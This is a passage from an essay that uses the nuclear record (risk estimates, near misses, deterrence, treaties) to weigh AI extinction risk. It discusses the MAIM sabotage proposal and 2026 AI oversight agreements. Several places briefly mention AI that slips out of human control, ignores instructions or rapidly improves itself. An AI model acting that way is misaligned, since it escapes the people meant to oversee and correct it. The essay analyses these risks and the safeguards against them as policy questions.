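| 3.6% | 5% | 6% |
| 7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the world would have had a 44% chance of reaching 2026 without one, so the record is consistent with that risk. At 7% a year, the chance would have been about one in 360. Statisticians commonly reject a hypothesis if it gave the observed result, or anything more extreme, less than a 5% chance. By that standard, the 81 years without nuclear war rule out a constant yearly risk above about 3.6%, or 3.8% if the count starts in 1949.

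Below that threshold, the 81-year record is only weak evidence for one estimate of the risk over another. An annual risk of 1% is ten times a risk of 0.1%, yet 81 years without nuclear war are only about twice as likely under the lower figure. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should now favour the lower one by about two to one.

People who want a single number often use a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which divides the number of times an event has happened, plus one, by the number of chances it has had, plus two. With no wars in 81 years, this gives 1/83, or about 1.2% for the next year (1.3% counting from 1949). The rule assumes that, before looking at the record, every yearly risk from 0% to 100% was equally likely. It would therefore have put the chance of war in the first year at 50%, an oddly high starting point. Another standard starting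 assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 0.6%, so the estimate changes by a factor of two depending on a choice that has nothing to do with nuclear history.

Moving the start to 1949 barely changes these results, but it gives a reason, other than the effect on the estimate, for leaving out Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the only nuclear war there has been. In 1945 one country had the bomb and could use it without fear of nuclear retaliation, which is no longer true. For this reason, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, distrust the rate of 1 in 72 suggested by one nuclear war in the 72 years up to then. If the count includes 1945, Laplace's rule gives about 2.4%, twice the estimate from a count that begins just after Nagasaki.

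The assumption of a constant risk is also false. The danger depends on who is in power and what they are fighting over, and much of it may have come in a few weeks of crisis. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) cites President Kennedy's guess that the Cuban missile crisis had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. If Kennedy was right, and every other year since 1945 was perfectly safe, the world had a two-in-three chance of avoiding nuclear war until now. A steady risk of 0.5% a year gives the same chance. Surviving 81 years is therefore evidence against a very high total risk over the period, but it is a poor guide to the risk in any particular year. Bunn also reports that in 2022 American agencies saw a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Anyone who believed that estimate should have relied on it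 rather than on the long-run average.

### Adding the near misses

Counting years without nuclear war gives 1962 and 1994 the same weight. A model that uses near misses can do better, at least in principle. If each of the 13 incidents in the Chatham House review had a 5% chance of escalating to nuclear war, the probability that none would escalate was 0.95^13, or 51%. If each had a 0.5% chance, the probability was 94%. Over 81 years, these chances correspond to yearly risks of roughly 0.8% and 0.08%.

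Survival again does little to decide between the two figures. Someone who gave them equal weight beforehand should now put about 35% on the higher one. The rest of the evidence has to come from the incidents, and historians' estimates of how dangerous those were differ by more than a factor of ten. Tertrais would probably consider 0.5% too high for most of them.

Baum and colleagues compiled 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. If each had carried a 5% chance of causing one, humanity would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through them all without a nuclear war. So it is hard for a pessimist to cite a long list and also claim that the typical incident on it was very dangerous. Long lists inevitably include weaker cases. One example, described in Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?*, is a 1960 alarm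 in which an early-warning system reported missiles with "99.9% certainty" after detecting the rising moon.

Martin Hellman, an American engineer, tried to get more out of the record by breaking the road to war into steps. He considered only crises like the Cuban one, and multiplied four numbers:

1. How often an event occurs that could start such a crisis: 0.06 a year.
2. The chance that it grows into a full crisis: 33%.
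3. The chance that the crisis leads someone to use a nuclear weapon: 10% to 50%.
4. The chance that this first use grows into full-scale war: 10% to 50%.

The product runs from about 0.02% to 0.5% a year, or one in 5,000 to one in 200. Hellman took the first two numbers from history. He had to guess the others because no such crisis has reached those steps. The guesses account for the whole 25-fold spread. Baum and colleagues add that even the historical numbers are uncertain. Hellman found only three possible initiating events, and with slightly different luck there might have been one or five.

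Their own model is broader, with 14 scenarios covering both deliberate first strikes and attacks launched in response to a false alarm. They declined to estimate a total probability because that would require "considerable guesswork". That seems the right decision. Including more scenarios helps people see where the danger comes from and which step they might block, but someone still has to estimate probabilities for events that have never happened.

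### What forecasters expect

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5%, the median superforecaster said 1%, and a sample of the American public said 10%. These estimates are guesses, but the median expert or superforecaster reported spending nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

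Williams and colleagues also converted earlier surveys to yearly rates, including the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports that 169 people in the tournament forecast nuclear catastrophe and nuclear extinction as separate questions. In the table, the yearly rates for 2024 come from spreading each forecast evenly over about 20 years.

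| Forecasters | Event | Median forecast | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | At least a tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 4% | 0.05% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | 10 million deaths before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
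| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% |
| American public, 2024 | The same | 10% | 0.5% |

The recent figures are well below Laplace's 1.2%, but much of the gap comes from how the event is defined. The 1.2% covers any nuclear attack on another state, while the 2024 study required 10 million deaths. If one nuclear war in four were that deadly, the experts' 0.25% would imply a risk of about 1% for nuclear war of any size. People who quote "the probability of nuclear war" without defining it can easily be wrong by a factor of five or ten.

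Small yearly risks also add up. Bunn gives the example of a yearly risk of one in a thousand, which comes to almost 10% over a century.

The gap between experts and superforecasters is harder to explain away, since both groups answered the same question. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved while they were still in the tournament. Nobody has a track record of forecasting large nuclear wars, so there is less reason than usual to prefer the superforecasters' estimates. The lack of a disaster so far also does little to discredit the more worried groups. The 2005 panel gave a 20% chance of an attack within ten years and an 80% chance of none, which is what happened.

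Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the literature's assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and run "from zero to certainty". The record rules out a yearly probability near certainty. Any estimate from a few hundredths of a percent to about 2% a year would be reasonable, and where a person falls in that range will depend mostly on how they judge cases like B-59.

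### Does it matter that only survivors can count the years?

So far we have treated the years without nuclear war as ordinary evidence, like a run of dry days when estimating the chance of rain. Many pessimists object to this because a war that killed everyone would leave nobody to count the years. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because only some outcomes leave observers, or because people choose only some cases to compare.

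Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave the first kind its best-known form. Their simplest model has two numbers: P, the chance that a catastrophe occurs in some period, and Q, the chance that people survive it. Imagine 100 planets like Earth, with P at 50% and Q at 10%. On 50 planets nothing happens. The other 50 suffer the catastrophe, which leaves survivors on five. Observers now live on 55 planets, and only five of those, or 9%, have the catastrophe in their past. Observers who took 9% as the risk would be too low by a factor of 5.5. In general the factor is

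(1 − P + PQ) / Q

and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly wipe them out.

They list nuclear war among the existential risks, but wrote mainly about asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards. The correction depends on Q, and for nuclear war it is probably small. Suppose Q is 90%, so that a nuclear war would leave people alive to write about it nine times out of ten. Of the 50 planets with a war, 45 then have historians, and observers find a war in the past of 45 planets out of 95. That is 47%, close to the true figure of 50%. Scouras denies that nuclear war is an existential risk at all. If that is right, Q is 100% and no correction is needed.

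One could count people rather than planets, since a war with survivors still leaves fewer people to look back on it. If the war killed a third of humanity, the factor would be 1.25 with P at 50%, which is small beside estimates that already differ tenfold. If the Cuban crisis had led to nuclear war, there would very likely be people in Argentina or New Zealand today who knew about it. Nobody remembers such a war, which is good evidence that more than luck prevented one in most years.

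A more basic objection applies even to catastrophes that leave no survivors. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that whether they could have had other evidence doesn't matter in itself. He imagines Jack, who lives on an Earth prone to supervolcanoes, and Jill, who watches from a Mars where nobody faces extinction. Only Jill would be alive to observe an Earth where an eruption had killed everyone. But both know that Earth's population has survived for a very large number of generations, and Thomas argues that both should draw the same conclusion about the risk of eruptions.

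The example of the 100 planets leaves out that the observers don't know P and have to estimate it. A planet that has survived for a long time is more likely to be one where P is low. According to Thomas, this cancels the distortion that Ćirković and colleagues describe, so over a long record the observed frequency of disasters is a fair guide to the true frequency.

Rose (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that shares the paper's title, set off a discussion in which a commenter, Trammell, worked an example. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is either 50% or 10%, and both are equally likely at the start. After one year of survival, the chance that the risk is 50% should fall to 5/14, or about 36%. This is the answer anyone would give if the event were rain. The two main rival rules for reasoning about one's own existence also give 5/14 in this case, although they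 famously disagree elsewhere. (One rule treats you as a random member of the people who actually exist, and the other gives extra weight to worlds that contain more people.)

Some arguments for the shadow remain. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, showed that with a second planet the first rule gives 38.5% and the second gives 35.7%. Trammell replied that this small gap comes from a different puzzle about how many people will ever live. Scott Alexander thought the shadow might still hold for someone who believes in many planets and accepts odd choices about whom to count as an observer. But nobody in the discussion defended the strong claim that we learn nothing from survival. For nuclear war, where the shadow was already weak, a pessimist shouldn't rely on it.

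### Choosing only the technologies that turned out safe

The other kind of selection effect doesn't involve extinction, and it weakens some popular arguments for optimism much more than the first kind does. In an example from Thomas, David seeks out ten people aged 100 who follow a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because David would have found some centenarians even if the diet were quite unhealthy. But if he had chosen ten people at random when they were young, and all ten had reached 100, he would have learned something important.

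Optimists who point out that people once feared the printing press, the railway and the computer are in David's position. Alexander disliked the coffee comparison for the same reason. Suppose 100 new technologies attracted serious warnings, and 70 proved safe and 30 did not. A list drawn only from the safe ones would look the same if 30 had proved safe and 70 had not. These lists leave out passenger airships and the pesticides that governments later banned.

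This survivorship bias largely doesn't affect the nuclear example. If there had been a nuclear war in 1962 with many survivors, people would still cite nuclear weapons in arguments about AI, but pessimists would be the ones citing them. But optimists reintroduce the bias when they add the railway and the computer to the nuclear record to make one case look like several.

### What carries over to AI

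The crudest way to apply the nuclear record to AI is to assume the same odds, and those are less reassuring than people expect. After 81 years without nuclear war, Laplace's rule puts the chance of at least one in the next ten years at 10/92, or about 11%. Someone who treated AI as another bomb would give the AI equivalent of a nuclear war the same chance within a decade. Hubinger, whose warning the nuclear comparison is meant to answer, put the chance of extinction at more than 10%.

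An optimist should lower the 11% estimate considerably, since a limited nuclear war would fall far short of extinction. Using the Jeffreys prior would also lower it to about 6%. But 81 years is too short to refute a forecast of 10% a decade, because even at that rate humanity would have had about a 43% chance of getting through those years safely.

A more sensible approach is to treat survival as evidence about people, since they are common to both cases. Suppose humanity is either competent, with a 95% chance of surviving each dangerous technology it invents, or merely lucky so far, with a 50% chance each time. If these two possibilities are given equal odds before looking at the nuclear record, the forecast chance of surviving any one technology is 72.5%, the average of the two.

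Now add the fact that humanity survived nuclear weapons. A competent humanity was nearly twice as likely to do so, and the chance that humanity is competent rises from 50% to 65.5% (0.475 divided by 0.725). The forecast for the next technology becomes

0.655 × 95% + 0.345 × 50% = 79.5%

The optimist is right that survival is some evidence of lower risk. On these made-up but not unreasonable figures, it reduces the estimated chance of disaster by about a quarter, from 27.5% to 20.5%.

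The nuclear record is weaker evidence if AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that matter. Suppose there is only an even chance that the competence which got people through the Cold War is relevant to AI, and that otherwise the forecast stays where it was. The forecast then rises to 76% instead of 79.5%. Or suppose the competence does carry over but AI is harder, so that humanity survives it 80% of the time if it is competent and 30% of the time if it was only lucky with nuclear weapons. The nuclear record still raises the forecast from 55% to about 63%, but the extra difficulty lowers it by about twice that much, and nuclear history can't show how large the extra difficulty is.

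How humanity survived is also evidence. A pessimist can argue that escapes like the one on B-59 are more likely in a world where humanity is merely lucky. Suppose they are twice as likely. The chance that humanity is competent then drops to about 49%, and the forecast falls to 72%, slightly below where it began. The reply about luck works when other evidence like this offsets the 81 years, which still count as evidence. How much the near misses should count is open to dispute, and a factor of two may be too high, because many of them ended thanks to checks that people had built. But a factor of two isn't an extreme view of nuclear history, and it is enough to cancel the gain from the 81 years.

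### What the reply about luck costs pessimists

Some pessimists say that humanity survived nuclear weapons by luck. The warheads still exist, so if the danger was high and nothing has removed it, a world without advanced AI isn't safe either, and a technology that might reduce the danger becomes more valuable. Some optimists conclude that humanity should build AI quickly because it is the most likely way to escape this danger. They imagine AI systems that give leaders better advice in a crisis or find settlements that human diplomats would miss.

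The higher the yearly risk of nuclear war, the more risk a delay to advanced AI could add. Suppose the yearly risk is 1%, advanced AI would halve it, and governments delay AI by ten years. The chance of a nuclear war during the delay is then 9.6% instead of 4.9%, so the delay adds nearly five percentage points. With a yearly risk of 0.05%, the superforecasters' rate for a war that kills 10 million, the same delay adds a quarter of a point. A delay therefore appears more dangerous the more a pessimist attributes our survival so far to luck, because that implies a higher yearly risk.

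Five points is a lot, but pessimists usually care most about existential catastrophe, and few nuclear wars would cause one. If one in ten did, the delay would add about half a point of existential risk. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate would accept that if ten more years of work lowered the risk from AI by even one point. The delay looks worse for the pessimist if ordinary deaths also count heavily, as they surely should, since a nuclear war that humanity survived could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

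The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that AI would halve the risk. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could instead raise the risk by speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information during a crisis. Faster escalation could deprive someone in Petrov's position of the few seconds he had to doubt his screen. An AI able to settle disputes between nuclear powers would also have to be very capable and very widely trusted, and pessimists think nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe.

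There are also ways to lower nuclear risk without AI. The median expert in the study by Williams and colleagues thought that six policies together would halve the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, the same reduction the optimist's example assumes AI would achieve. The experts' two favourite policies were a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, and reviews in which each state looks for ways its own weapons could go off by mistake or accident. Neither needs a scientific breakthrough. But the same experts gave each only a 15% chance of adoption, and an optimist can fairly doubt that governments will do in the next 20 years what they have put off for so long.

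## Did deterrence, treaties and restraint keep the peace, and could they work for AI?

The main alternative explanation to luck is that people deliberately prevented nuclear war. Leaders feared retaliation, using the bomb came to seem unthinkable, and governments signed agreements and put locks on weapons to make accidents less likely. If these efforts explain most of the 81 years without nuclear war, the record is more encouraging than pessimists allow, but only for technologies where similar measures are possible.

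### Fear of retaliation

In the simplest version of deterrence, a leader considering an attack compares what he would gain with the damage from retaliation, multiplied by the chance of retaliation. Suppose he would give up at most one of his own cities for victory, and retaliation would destroy ten. Any chance of retaliation above 10% should then stop him. If retaliation would destroy a hundred cities, any chance above 1% should be enough. Because the damage would be so large, the threat can work even when nobody is sure the other side would carry it out.

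For deterrence to work, a leader considering an attack has to know roughly what the weapons do, as everyone did after Hiroshima. He also has to expect the victim to identify him, which is easy when the missiles are launched from his own territory. Enough of the victim's weapons must survive his first strike, which is why several nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines. If neither side's weapons could survive, each would have a reason to shoot first in a crisis. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, adds a condition from Thomas Schelling, an economist who did much to develop the theory. The threatened side must believe that it will escape punishment if it holds back, because a state that expects to be attacked anyway has little reason for restraint.

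The Cold War fits this fairly well. Washington and Moscow armed each other's enemies for four decades but avoided open war with each other. Mueller thinks they would have avoided it without the bomb, which is impossible to test. Even if deterrence did keep the peace between them, it does little to prevent war by mistake. Savitsky called for his torpedo because he thought the war had already begun, and a false alarm can set off forces that are ready to retaliate within minutes. Deterrence also doesn't explain why nuclear states held back against enemies who had no bomb. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan, and neither used a nuclear weapon.

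### The norm against use

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald tried to fill the second gap in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) by comparing American decisions about Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. In 1945 few officials thought the atomic bomb needed special justification. During the Korean War they worried about how the world would react to another nuclear attack, and by 1991 they barely considered one. Tannenwald accepts that deterrence mattered, but thinks a norm against first use also developed, partly because protest movements and non-nuclear states worked to stigmatise the weapons.

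Jensen (2021), in an essay for *The Montréal Review*, traces the same change in individual leaders. Truman first learned of the bomb in a 45-minute briefing less than four months before Hiroshima, and the panels that advised on its use included no one who urged caution. A few years later he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who among other provocations had proposed dropping a couple of dozen atomic bombs along the Chinese border with North Korea. Eisenhower at first spoke of nuclear weapons as if they were ordinary ammunition, but later rejected several plans for limited nuclear use. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, thought the superpowers might fight by agreed rules until the Cuban missile crisis convinced him that nobody could control such a confrontation. Jensen argues that these leaders changed because they came to see no political point in a victory that would ruin the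 winner and make it a pariah.

It's hard to know how much pressure the norm could withstand. In a 2017 survey experiment, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran. Nearly 60% approved of a nuclear attack that would kill two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Leaders may feel more bound by the norm than voters do, or the norm may have held because no president since Truman has thought that breaking it would win a war without serious harm to the United States.

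A similar norm for AI would have to restrict the building of more powerful systems, which is what worries pessimists, rather than the use of AI, which is routine. Violations would also be harder to detect. Everyone would notice a nuclear explosion in a city, but outsiders may not notice a company building a more powerful system. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine a taboo on making AI more capable, like the one on human cloning. They suggest that people who hope for a ban should be ready to use AI accidents to get it. The nuclear norm developed only after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Leaders deciding about AI have had many warnings but no comparable disaster, so in that respect they are closer to Truman before the bombings in 1945 than to Kennedy in 1962.

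### Treaties, telephones and locks

The first and most ambitious attempt to control the bomb failed. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with the mines. The authority would inspect every country, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come before controls. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. The talks produced no agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

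Pessimists who want international control of AI before the race goes further are asking for something like the Baruch Plan, so its failure should worry them. It failed even though only one country had the bomb in 1946, that country was offering to give it up, and the war had just shown what the bomb did. Optimists can answer that humanity survived without the plan and that smaller agreements came later.

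Most of those agreements followed a scare. During the Cuban crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. That August they banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, though both went on testing underground. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) ended in 1972 with a freeze on long-range missile launchers and a companion treaty limiting missile defences. In 1987 the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished a class of ground-launched missiles. The two sides destroyed 2,692 of them, and each let the other's inspectors watch.

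From the early 1960s the United States also fitted coded locks to its nuclear weapons in Europe, so that a crew could not fire one without a code from higher up. Such a lock on B-59's torpedo would have made Savitsky's order harmless. But locks depend on the people who set them. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, later said that the code for the Minuteman missiles had been a row of zeros for years, though the Air Force disputes this.

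Few of these measures existed before 1962, so they can't explain most of the first 17 years of peace, which depended on deterrence, the young norm, luck, or a general lack of interest in another world war. The number of warheads kept rising until 1986 despite the treaties. The measures probably did more to keep the peace in later decades, when each side knew more about the other's forces and the two had practice talking.

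Much of this structure is now gone. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. New START is gone too, so no treaty limits the size of the US or Russian arsenal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the long peace has made states complacent, so that they behave as if deterrence will last forever when it is nearly certain to fail in the long run. Any constant yearly risk does imply eventual failure, but it could take centuries. The chance of a war reaches one half after about 690 years if the risk is 0.1% a year, and after about 69 years if it is 1%. At either rate, optimists who credit the treaties with keeping the peace should be unhappy about losing them.

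### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known proposal for an AI version of deterrence. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The paper uses "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A state that had it alone might be able to dominate every other state, so its rivals would spy on the leading project and sabotage it before it succeeded, starting with covert interference and cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. If every government expects this, none has much reason to rush to build superintelligence.

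Hendrycks and colleagues say that states would have to maintain such a balance deliberately. One precedent they cite is the 1972 missile-defence treaty, in which each superpower agreed to stay vulnerable so that the other could trust its own deterrent. For AI, that would mean leaving data centres open to attack and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them.

Several critics replied that the comparison with nuclear weapons breaks down. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, listed seven conditions behind nuclear deterrence and argued that AI lacks most of them or may lack them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered these and other critics. Side by side, the positions are roughly these:

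| Nuclear deterrence has | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Hendrycks and Khoja's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | Progress is gradual | Fully automated AI research is a line, and vague threats also deter |
| Attacks that are easy to see | Projects could hide or spread out | Data centres are huge and hot, and company security is poor |
| A known attacker | AI could disguise who attacked | Sabotage deters even if nobody can trace it |
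| Forces that survive a first strike | Unclear | The plan doesn't depend on retaliation |
| Retaliation that works | Sabotage might fail | The hardware is costly and its supply chains fragile |
| Weapons that stay under control | People could lose control of AI | Rivals then have more reason to step in |
| Shared understanding | Hardly anyone thinks this way yet | Strategists will learn, as they did with the bomb |

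Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM is a plan for striking early, so it need not meet every condition for retaliation. But for the same reason, the long nuclear peace is not much evidence that it would work. The relevant precedents are attacks on weapons programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Hendrycks and Khoja point to American action against Iran's programme. None of those countries could reply with a nuclear weapon. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine Washington or Beijing going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something as harmless-looking as AI development, though they add that a government might take the risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

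The red line is also unclear, because the shift to automated AI research is gradual, with each new model speeding up researchers a bit more. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already have begun, given how much AI engineering coding agents now do. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI, points out that automated AI research is about the last point at which anyone could react. It also finds the proposal circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

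If a government does see the line and acts, it can corrupt a training run with a cyberattack, but developers can go back to an earlier saved copy. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably hit only about 11% of the machines it could have. In the war games the essay describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued, but more slowly.

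The hardest objection to answer comes from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. A nuclear attacker risks losing far more than he could gain. But a state that races for superintelligence risks losing only its AI project to sabotage, and it would lose the same project by giving in to the threat, so it might as well race. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still push a state towards slower and less risky methods, and force it to spend money on defences. This is plausible, but weaker than the claim that made the proposal famous.

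Delaney, one of the original critics, later put numbers on the dispute in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that Washington would back down in response. Together, these imply about a 25% chance that all three would happen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) likewise expect deterrence to slow AI but not stop it permanently. They also warn that if companies secured their projects against hackers, the only threat left would be missiles.

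### Could AI weaken the nuclear deterrent?

Advanced AI might also weaken the deterrence that has kept nuclear weapons unused. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with a lead in AI might then build hardware faster than its enemy and become able to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces in one strike. Rendall and colleagues cite other analysts who worry that AI could find hidden submarines or run a missile defence that nothing gets through.

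One reply is that the side hiding its weapons will have AI too. According to Lonergan, Edward Geist thinks AI may be a "fog of war machine", better at deceiving an enemy than at seeing through deception. The political scientist James Fearon also expects countermeasures to keep working, even against superintelligence. A disarming strike has to be almost perfect, because even a little retaliation is enough to deter. A strike that destroyed 99% of China's roughly 600 warheads would leave six, and few leaders would accept losing six cities to win.

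This addresses whether such a strike would work better than it addresses whether anyone would fear one. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears could make states quicker to launch in a crisis. A government that thought its missiles would soon be useless might keep them on higher alert or give a computer part of the launch decision, for which the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Either change would make the next false alarm more dangerous than the one Petrov faced.

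### Bombs never had customers

Contractors made money from building warheads, but stored warheads earned nothing, and governments were the only buyers and could stop buying. Jensen thinks other countries learned from the Cold War that nuclear weapons were ruinously expensive and impossible to use, which must have made them easier to give up. A developer that stops improving its models gives up its product, and a country that makes it stop may also give up medicines and economic growth. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that a ban on more capable AI would last, partly because everyone would have to agree to it while still wanting the benefits.

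Military and civilian uses of AI are also hard to separate. Lonergan cites the comparison of AI to electricity, which modern armies and economies use in everything they do. Lonergan also cites research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which found that this overlap affects whether arms control is workable. The negotiators of the INF Treaty could count missiles, whereas an AI model that writes software for a bank may also be able to find flaws in an enemy's network.

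Unlike AI, nuclear weapons had no commercial market, which probably did help the treaties, though it did little for deterrence. But a market gives companies some reason to make AI safer, because customers don't want products that ignore instructions or cause disasters. Companies also answer to courts and regulators, as the Soviet missile forces never did, though whether that helps depends on what governments ask of them.

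### What governments have agreed about AI

The United States and China have so far asked for little that is binding. Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September 2026 and urged safeguards on AI, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two presidents agreed to create a channel for AI safety and to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

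Five days later Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On 3 December the White House task force and the companies set the first deadlines: the end of the month for hiring outside auditors, and dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

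After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). A year earlier, Lonergan had noted that the two countries struggled to agree even on what human control of AI-enabled weapons means. According to the White House, Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding when they met in November 2024, that humans should control the decision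 to use nuclear weapons.

The safety channel is a plausible counterpart to the nuclear hotline, and the companies' internal controls partly serve the same purpose as the locks on nuclear weapons. Nothing in these agreements resembles SALT or the INF Treaty. They don't limit how capable a model may be, and no government has a right to inspect another's data centres.

### Warnings that help prevent what they predict

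Some of the people who frightened the public about nuclear weapons also helped make them safer. In 1960 Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, proposed to Khrushchev a hotline between Washington and Moscow, three years before one existed. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists published a manifesto warning that nuclear weapons could end the human race. It led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs met, and those meetings contributed to the test ban. In October 1983 Ronald Reagan watched a preview of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. Four years later he signed the INF Treaty. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and the film alone didn't produce the treaty, but the warnings probably made some difference.

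Suppose the chance of nuclear war during the Cold War was 40% if everyone ignored the danger and 10% if people worked to reduce it. People did work to reduce it, and at 10%, peace was the likely outcome. That peace is very little evidence about the 40% figure, because there was no Cold War in which everyone ignored the danger.

The lesson of the nuclear record therefore depends on why humanity survived. If it was luck, the record gives little comfort. If it was effort, the record is encouraging only if people make a similar effort with AI. Surviving the bomb suggests that humanity can leave AI alone only if the danger was small all along, as Mueller believes, and the scene on B-59's conning tower counts against that. Many people who tell AI pessimists to relax credit deterrence and treaties for nuclear survival, even though only Mueller's explanation would support their confidence.

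The optimist's best answer is that the effort has already begun, and sooner than it did for the bomb. The hotline came 18 years after Hiroshima, and the first limits on missiles came 27 years after it. The AI channel and the accord came less than four years after ChatGPT's release, before any disaster on the scale of Hiroshima. The first nuclear agreements were also weak. The hotline removed no weapons and the test ban allowed underground tests, but they gave both sides practice for later treaties.

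Around the start of December 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft appealed to Congress for limits on their own industry. According to Dobie, they want compulsory audits, independent evaluators inside the companies, government power to block unsafe releases, and a bar on further advances until companies prove that their safeguards work. He finds it odd that people would ask others to stop them when they could stop themselves. It is less odd given that each company fears being the first to restrain itself, as each government did over the Baruch Plan in 1946.

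A pessimist can welcome these steps and still worry that progress will be too slow. The nuclear powers had decades to move from a telephone hotline to arms cuts verified by inspection, and deterrence held in the meantime. AI has no deterrent of comparable strength, and its abilities change between summits. Meanwhile, the G20 countries, including China and Russia, have endorsed a non-binding framework that favours light regulation and discourages new regulators. The American accord is voluntary, so its first real test will come when an outside auditor tells a company that a profitable model is unsafe and the company is free to ignore the finding.

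## Could nuclear weapons have killed everyone, and does AI allow fewer mistakes?

Surviving nuclear weapons can mean avoiding nuclear war or avoiding extinction, and people rarely say which they mean. Pessimists about AI fear extinction above all, so the nuclear precedent can reassure them only in the second sense. But if an all-out nuclear war would have left survivors, humanity would have outlived the Cold War even if one had broken out. Its survival would then be little evidence of how it handles threats that could kill everyone.

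### Soot and famine

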